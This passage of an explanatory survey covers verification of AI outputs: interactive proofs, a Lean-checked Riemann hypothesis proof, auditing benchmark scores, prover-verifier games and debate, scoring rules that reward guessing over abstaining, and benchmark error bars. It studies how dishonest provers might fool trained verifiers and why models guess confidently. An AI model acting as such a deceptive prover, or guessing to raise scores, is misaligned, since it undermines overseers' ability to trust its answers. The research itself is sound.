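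Sometimes no fast honest prover exists, but a developer can start with a proof and construct a problem from it. Amit and colleagues give the example of a prime p and the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find from p alone. The developer picks the factors first, multiplies them, adds 1 and keeps the result if it is prime. A model trained on such problems may learn patterns from the construction that do not hold for users' problems.

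Under certain assumptions, Transcript Learning needs a number of recordings proportional to (C/ε)², where C is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends and ε is the acceptable failure rate. Halving C would therefore cut the number of recordings to a quarter. One assumption is that the training objective is concave, so training cannot get stuck at a false peak. This is not true of neural networks in general, so developers have to measure how often a real model proves its answers. The verifier's soundness does not depend on how training goes.

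The experiments used a GPT model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs. For the last row, the model wrote out the first steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
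| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Every answer the verifier accepts is correct, but so are most of the answers it rejects. A rejection is therefore a reason to try again and doesn't mean the answer is wrong. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. Even with intermediate steps, about 65% of the rejected answers were correct.

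The single RLVF run took a month and four days on one graphics processor, while the runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. The models trained with intermediate steps proved their answers even for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples contained, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

Euclid's algorithm finds GCDs and coefficients without error, so the experiment is useful only as a test of the training methods. Each model also handled only one task. Training on verifier feedback has since become common under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of RLVF. But many of these systems check the model's answer against a stored correct answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A model trained this way may therefore be more accurate without being able to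 prove its answers to the user.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the main field in which per-input guarantees already work on hard problems. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Examples include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. The "interaction" is a single message in which the prover sends the whole proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it.

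On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests for AI-written proofs from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

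1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out, Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
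3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's definition and found that they were identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported file.

The third test is needed because a long program could prove a theorem with the right name but different content. Code can also hide an assumption by declaring it an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes, but one independent checker processed it in 28 minutes on a large server, and another took just over three minutes.

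Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, so acceptance by its kernel alone would leave some doubt. The previous section showed that a second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Here, different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Two of the checkers also have formal soundness proofs, which assume set theory. The checks ran on an inert export, which protects against malicious code in the original files.

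Some checkers failed on this valid proof. Older versions of two could not check it because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. Another ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 modules until Sutherland raised its limit. These failures of completeness cast no doubt on the result.

### The specification gap

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement means what people intended. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is short: if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Someone still has to confirm that ζ is the function mathematicians mean. A careless author might restrict s to numbers with a real part above 1, where the usual infinite series for ζ converges. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a short proof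 of it.

Experts had examined the definition of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof appeared, but this is not true of most new theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a count from the Xena post showing that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

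These formalizations are incomplete rather than mistranslated, and OpenAI never claimed that they were complete. The count therefore does not measure how often a formal statement has the wrong meaning, but it shows that a reader cannot rely on a paper having Lean code without comparing the statements. The code is still valuable, since the three papers retracted so far because of a sign error had no Lean code.

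Mistranslations could be more common among proved statements than among translations in general, because a wrong statement is sometimes easier to prove. Suppose a model translates 100 conjectures into Lean and gets 10 of them wrong in ways that make them trivial. If it then proves all 10 of these and 30 of the 90 faithful translations, all 40 proofs would pass the checker, but a quarter of them would prove the wrong statement.

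Nor does a certificate explain a proof. Cornelißen wrote two days after the release that nobody had yet understood Alpöge's argument.

### Checking a learned rule

A prover can also make a claim about a whole model. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed PAC verification, which could help a client who pays someone else to collect data and train a yes/no rule. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) develops the idea. The client wants a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in some class, and both the client and the prover can draw labelled examples from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the client must obtain such a rule if the prover is honest, and must either obtain one or reject the prover's claim if the prover is dishonest.

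Learning the rule takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d, but checking it can take as few as about √d. An example with d equally common points and two possible worlds shows where the square root comes from. In the first world, every label is a fair coin toss, so no rule beats 50%. In the second, each point slightly favours one label, and the best rule beats 50% by ε. A dishonest prover could present the second world as the first and deliver a useless rule, so the client has to tell the two worlds apart.

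A point helps the client only if it appears more than once in the sample, because the client does not know which label the point favours. Repeats begin after about √d draws, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is likely to include a shared birthday. With 10,000 points, the first repeat typically comes after a hundred or so examples. Mutreja and Shafer prove that every class requires at least about √d/ε² examples. The saving is therefore at most quadratic, and for some classes there is none.

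They also give a protocol that reaches √d for rules that answer "yes" inside any of d intervals on a line.

1. The prover divides the line into d/ε pieces of equal probability and sends the client a summary of how common each piece and its labels are.
2. The client tests the summary against a small sample of its own, which takes far fewer examples than building the summary would.
3. If the summary passes, it contains enough information to find a nearly optimal set of intervals.

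The protocol reduces the number of examples the client needs, but the honest prover needs many more. For 100 intervals and an ε of 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the client needs about 3,000 examples, a learner working alone would need about 10,000, and the honest prover needs about 100 million. The protocol makes sense only if examples are much easier for the prover to obtain than for the client.

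*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the number of examples the client needs by assuming that the same input always has the same label. For rules that depend on only k of n yes/no inputs, with every combination of inputs equally likely, the client needs a number of examples proportional to 2^k, however large n is. If the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class, but no real service has such power.

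These classes are much simpler than a large language model, and the best rule in a class may still be poor. Mutreja and Shafer therefore offer a second definition, which requires the rule to be nearly as good as the average output of a particular training algorithm. This is closer to what a client would buy, since most practical algorithms have not been proven to find the best rule.

### Proving a test result

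More often, a customer wants to know whether a reported score is true. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a model owner's score without repeating the whole evaluation. In the simplest protocol, the owner grades every answer and the auditor regrades a few.

Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 prompts and the owner reports that the model answered 9,000 of them correctly. If the true number is 8,500, at least 500 of the owner's marks are false. The auditor re-marks 59 answers at random and rejects the claim if any mark is false. The chance of missing all the false marks is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The owner has to commit to all the marks before learning which ones the auditor will check.

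Let g be the difference between the smallest misstatement the auditor must catch and the largest it should tolerate. Ignoring constants, an auditor working alone needs about 1/g² evaluations, while one with the owner's help needs about 1/g. If g is one percentage point, the owner's help reduces the auditor's evaluations from about 10,000 to about 100. The owner still has to carry out about 1/g² evaluations. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither the owner nor the assisted auditor can manage with substantially fewer evaluations for the counting problem at the core of their method. They also give a protocol in which the owner sends much less data than a full list of marks.

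The auditor has fewer answers to mark, but still needs about 1/g² fresh prompts if they come from real use. The saving is still worthwhile when experts have to mark the answers by hand. If a program generates the prompts from random seeds, the auditor needs only about 1/g prompts, and both sides can take the seeds from a public source such as lottery numbers. The certified score then applies to synthetic prompts, which may differ from what users ask.

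An auditor and an owner may also disagree honestly, especially about whether an answer is safe or culturally appropriate, so a single differing score no longer proves that the owner lied. In Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case, the owner states the total score for the whole sample and then for each half. The auditor picks a half at random, and they repeat the process on that half until one answer remains. The auditor then compares its own score for that answer with the owner's and records a failure with probability equal to the difference.

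Let κ be the average difference between the two evaluators' scores. For yes/no marks, this is the share of answers on which they disagree. An honest owner fails the comparison at a rate of at most κ, while disagreement can hide up to κ of a false claim. The auditor can therefore tell honest claims from false ones only if g exceeds 2κ. If the evaluators disagree on 5% of answers, the protocol cannot certify a score when g is 10 points or less. If g is 15 points, the auditor needs about 60 evaluations, compared with 7 if the evaluators always agreed, again ignoring constants.

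The method also covers measures such as group fairness, calibration and harmlessness, which reduce to a few such averages. It assumes that the owner does not change the model during the audit and that the model gives one fixed output for each input. For a language model that draws its answers at random, the two sides would also have to fix the random numbers. Even then, the certificate covers the average score, not any single answer.

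### When nobody can write the verifier

For most questions people ask language models, nobody can write a program that recognises a correct answer, such as one that decides whether a biography is accurate or a summary is fair. A developer can instead train a verifier, either on labelled reasoning traces, as described earlier, or against an opponent. In a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier learns to make correct decisions while a more capable prover learns to influence those decisions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a weak but trusted model that questions a stronger one about whether its code matches a written description.

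The aim is for training to reach an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. That equilibrium should be a sound and complete proof system, but it may not be. Suppose 60% of claims are true, the prover sends gibberish and the verifier accepts every claim, including the false ones. The prover cannot do better because all its claims are already accepted. The verifier is right 60% of the time and cannot do better because the gibberish doesn't help it tell true claims from false ones.

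For single-message proofs, Paradise states that an equilibrium implies soundness and completeness only if the verifier commits to its rule before the prover chooses a strategy. The verifier then has to choose a rule that withstands the best attempt to exploit it. Hammond and Adam-Day show that even this result depends on restricting the strategies available to the two sides. Without those restrictions, a protocol may be such an equilibrium without being a valid proof system, or the reverse.

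Training usually minimises the average loss, which can be low even if the prover can fool the verifier on some inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day also consider minimising the worst loss, but a developer can measure the worst loss only on the labelled examples. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and Adam-Day summarise, the verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks over several rounds of training. This is encouraging, but a verifier that resists the attacks in an experiment may not be sound against every prover.

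A person can also act as the verifier. In debate, two models defend opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. In a simple version, each model gives its own account of a million-step computation. If they disagree about the result, they compare their accounts at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. About 20 comparisons identify one disputed step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of questions to a human judge is enough to verify any polynomial-time computation.

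The practical gains have been modest so far. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that two debaters helped more than a single adviser, but that debate improved only a little on the judge's unaided performance. They suggested this was partly because they had not trained the models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate, and the judge's accuracy rose.

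Human judges also make mistakes. As with automatic verifiers, adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If all the judges share a misconception, a dishonest debater can try to steer the dispute towards it.

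## Scoring rules that reward guessing or abstaining

The audits in the previous section can confirm that a reported score is accurate, but not that the scoring rule rewards the behaviour users want. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention scores the same as an error, so guessing can raise an unsure model's score but never lower it.

Kalai and colleagues prove in their *Nature* paper that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining when wrong answers and abstentions both score 0. Suppose a question has finitely many possible answers, and the grader accepts at least one of them. The model's probabilities that each answer is acceptable then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive probability of being accepted. Giving that answer therefore has a positive expected score. For example, a model that guesses 1,000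 unknown birthdays will get about 3 right and 997 wrong on average, and it will usually outscore one that always answers "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

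### A penalty for errors

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is positive exactly when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
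| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The idea of abstaining when unsure is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability that the best guess is correct falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. Some school exams use the same principle. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

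GPT-5-mini ranks ahead of o4-mini on the SimpleQA figures above if the penalty is greater than about 0.08. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that always abstained would score higher than both.

Abstaining below confidence t is the best policy only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are correct 60% of the time will answer too often at a penalty of 3. The threshold t also does not bound the error rate, unlike the thresholds in conformal abstention.

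### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners tell students how they will mark wrong answers, but evaluators have usually not told language models. A model's score under a hidden penalty therefore depends partly on whether it happens to assume the right penalty. If two models have the same knowledge and confidence, but one answers only when it is more than 50% confident and the other only when it is more than 90% confident, the hidden penalty determines which scores higher.

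Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, the added text includes the points for right and wrong answers and advice to abstain below 50% confidence. If there is no penalty, it includes a statement that only correct answers earn credit and advice to guess if unsure. An equivalent version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining.

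A tester can then ask the same question at several penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, which is impossible with a single hidden penalty. The tester can also compare models' knowledge without rewarding the one that guesses more. With a rubric that called for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

The same instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. Its earlier abstentions were therefore sensible for any user who minds wrong answers even slightly.

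### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces hallucination would raise a model's score under each scoring rule. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the method, then with it.

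| Model | Penalty 0, unstated (ordinary accuracy) | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

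The first two columns of scores differ by the error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, the method cut the error rate from 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy by 10 points. Ordinary accuracy reflects only the lost correct answers, so the method lowered all four models' scores on that measure. With open rubrics, the method raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

Abstaining has no benefit when the stated penalty is zero, so Kalai and colleagues had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains at this penalty, including the rise from 0.71 to 0.73, therefore come from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

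An unstated penalty of 1 would also have favoured the method for every model. A better reason to state the penalty is that doing so changes how models score without the method. When told about the penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 instead of 0.05, and Grok 4 scored 0.22 instead of 0.02. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 under a rubric that called for guesses, so its ordinary accuracy had partly measured how often it declined to guess.

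In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were correct. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. But a model with accurate confidence that did not apply the stated threshold would get the same result, so the scores alone do not establish overconfidence.

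### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, from four popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its graders rate responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

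Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which does not measure hallucination. A model that gets every question wrong and assigns 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a factual test that does penalise errors. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it does not know. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a "hallucination rate", defined as

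wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, unlike the error rate used so far, which is a share of all questions.

The rates vary widely. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

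The table shows why the rate should not be considered on its own. Some entries are calculated from rounded published figures, so they are approximate, especially those in the last column.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 11% | 54 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −90 |
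| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. It also has the best net score of any model on the test. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Argon would move from last place in the table to first. The last column assumes the models would answer the same questions at the higher penalty. A model told about that penalty might abstain more.

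A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues argue that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori, for instance, can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate its confidence. The 8% is consistent with this argument, but a model that abstained on nearly every question would also have a low rate.

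AA-Omniscience now counts toward a headline ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on the test and 5% to a low hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, guessing once more instead of abstaining is expected to raise the index only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A penalty of 2 for each wrong answer would set the same threshold. The threshold, and so the equivalent penalty, changes with the model's existing results.

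### Unstated stakes and hedged answers

Users seldom say how serious an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions without a rubric are closer to real use. A model may follow a stated threshold perfectly and still choose a poor one when none is given, so even after a good open-rubric result, developers need to test whether the model's default behaviour suits its users. A company that uses a model for one purpose could state a penalty in its standing instructions, but a general chatbot receives questions with very different stakes.

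A single penalty also treats all errors on a question alike. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, where an overestimate is worse than an underestimate. If overstating the capacity deserves a penalty of 99, the model should give a figure only if its confidence that the figure is not too high exceeds 99%. Much lower confidence that the figure is not too low could be enough. An open rubric that states one penalty cannot test whether a model accounts for this difference unaided. Kalai and colleagues suggest that unstated penalties suited to each question could test this, although someone would have to assess the harms.

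Some tasks call for little or no penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that in coding, attempts that might not work can be useful. If a programmer can run good tests on each attempt, a failed one wastes little more than the time to generate and test it.

Sorting responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions leaves no category for hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" when asked for a date. If true, this may be more useful than "I don't know", but a grader who expects an exact date will probably give it no credit. The same goes for "I would guess 30 September", which warns the user even if the date is wrong. Grading stated probabilities would capture more of this information and let users apply their own confidence thresholds. However, some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think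 it may often be better to withhold low-confidence answers from them.

### Whether grading explains persistent hallucination

Kalai and colleagues use these incentives to explain why language models still hallucinate after later training meant to prevent it. That training could teach a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer, but models are "always in exam mode" because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores.

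Kalai and colleagues reject the objection that the problem will disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable and a model that guesses will keep an advantage. They also argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucination has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing, and that developers of the main benchmarks should change their scoring instead.

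The proof and the survey show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it influences developers. The SimpleQA experiment compared scores for existing models. It did not train a model under either scoring rule or observe a developer's choice, so it is only indirect evidence about the cause.

The AA-Omniscience results suggest that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models guess. Companies that compete on many of the same benchmarks have released models with hallucination rates from 4% to 59%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the test, and Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the current version is 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. These falls may be a response to a test that penalises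 guessing, which would support Kalai and colleagues' proposal. They also show that a large reduction was possible while many other benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are harder to explain by incentives alone. If models guessed only because they assumed that errors carried no penalty, stating the penalty should have stopped the guessing, but it only reduced it. Training that rewarded accuracy may have made answering a habit too strong for one instruction to undo. The models may also estimate their own confidence poorly, in which case a better scoring rule would expose the problem, but developers would still have to find a way to fix it.

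## What a benchmark score establishes

Under any scoring rule, a benchmark score comes from a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical population of questions that test the same skill. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over that population.

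### Intervals for one score

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 independently drawn questions correctly. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of 100 questions to another. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The table shows four ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval from this result.

| Method | Interval | How it works |
|---|---|---|
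| Normal approximation | 72.2% to 87.8% | Adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors |
| Wilson score | 71.1% to 86.7% | Recomputes the standard error for each accuracy it considers |
| Exact binomial | 70.8% to 87.3% | Excludes any accuracy at which a result this high, or this low, has a probability below 2.5% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 66.4% to 93.6% | Adds and subtracts √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 100)) |

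Hoeffding's interval is the widest because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and does not use the observed variation. The exact binomial interval applies only to right-or-wrong scores, but it contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for any number of questions.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem and can be inaccurate for small samples. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. The exact interval runs from 83.2% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson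 intervals and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that it assumes. When the distributions differed, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

Small tests are common because questions that require experts are expensive to produce. Bowyer and colleagues mention a benchmark of 15 competition mathematics problems, one of 75 machine-learning competitions, and a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost about $2 million.

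A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the chance of a correct answer differs from question to question and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One third of the variance in the score then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the randomness of the answers. Miller calculates that asking each question four times and averaging the results halves the variance, while no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Lowering the model's temperature is not a substitute for repeats, because it can turn randomness within questions into differences between questions, which repeats cannot reduce. For example, at a temperature of zero, a true/false question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one that it always gets wrong.

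These differences add no uncertainty if the claim concerns only the questions on the list, as in the audit by Sarkar and Baichoo. In their best-of-N data, the differences accounted for about three quarters of the variance at 64 answers per question. An error bar is therefore ambiguous unless the tester specifies whether it covers only the listed questions or the larger population they came from.

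### Questions that come in groups

Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If a passage is confusing, a model may get every question about it wrong, so the answers are not independent. Suppose the 100 questions above come from 20 passages with five questions each, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong for each passage. The test then has only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 8.9 points instead of 4.

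Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. When scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic models, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. DROP has 9,622 questions, but the larger figure makes them worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

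The correction relies on a large number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow when data were scarce, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. Such mistakes appear to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

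### Comparing two or more models

Suppose model A answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 77%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.6 to 6.6 points, so B could be the better model.

But both models answered the same questions, and the same ones were probably hard for both. Suppose both were right on 730 questions, both were wrong on 160, A alone was right on 70, and B alone was right on 40. Only the 110 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong distinguish the models. The standard error of the average question-by-question difference is √((0.11 − 0.03²)/1,000), or about 1.0 point, and the interval is now about 1 to 5 points. The paired comparison uses the same answers as before, but it shows that A is better on this kind of question.

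Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is

n = 7.85 · v/δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. His example gives 969 questions for a difference of 3 points, but it contains a slip. The stated assumptions (evenly spread scores, a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers) imply that v is 1/12, not 1/9, so about 727 questions are enough. If each model instead gives one random answer per question, v rises to 5/12 and the number to about 3,600. A lead of one or two points on a test of a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence of anything.

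Leaderboards compare many models at once. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. It concluded that claims about their order are sound only if the tests compare the models' answers question by question and correct for multiple comparisons.

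### Using the same test again and again

These intervals assume that nobody used the test questions to build or choose the model. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all, Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the error in every score at once, with a margin of √(ln(2k/δ)/2n). With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points for one model and 7.3 points for a thousand.

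Reusing a test inflates scores much more when the developer uses earlier scores to design the next model. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers. Each submission scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The participant reverses all the answers in any submission that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of the submissions. After the reversals, each submission is right on slightly more than half of these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote scores about 60% after 100 submissions and about 79% after 1,000, while the best of 1,000 random submissions would score only about 55%. The vote's accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

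Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" that limits how much each result reveals about the test data. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added, so the developer learns about the test data mainly when a model has overfitted.

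In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a competition leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of 5 points and a starting score of 50%, a random submission in the example above would earn a new score less than once in a thousand attempts, so the participant would have almost nothing to combine. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions must grow with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many questions, and using ten accounts instead of one takes ten times as many.

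Developers of language models can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Scoring the chosen variant again using only new votes would remove this bias.

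### Contamination and the stability of rankings

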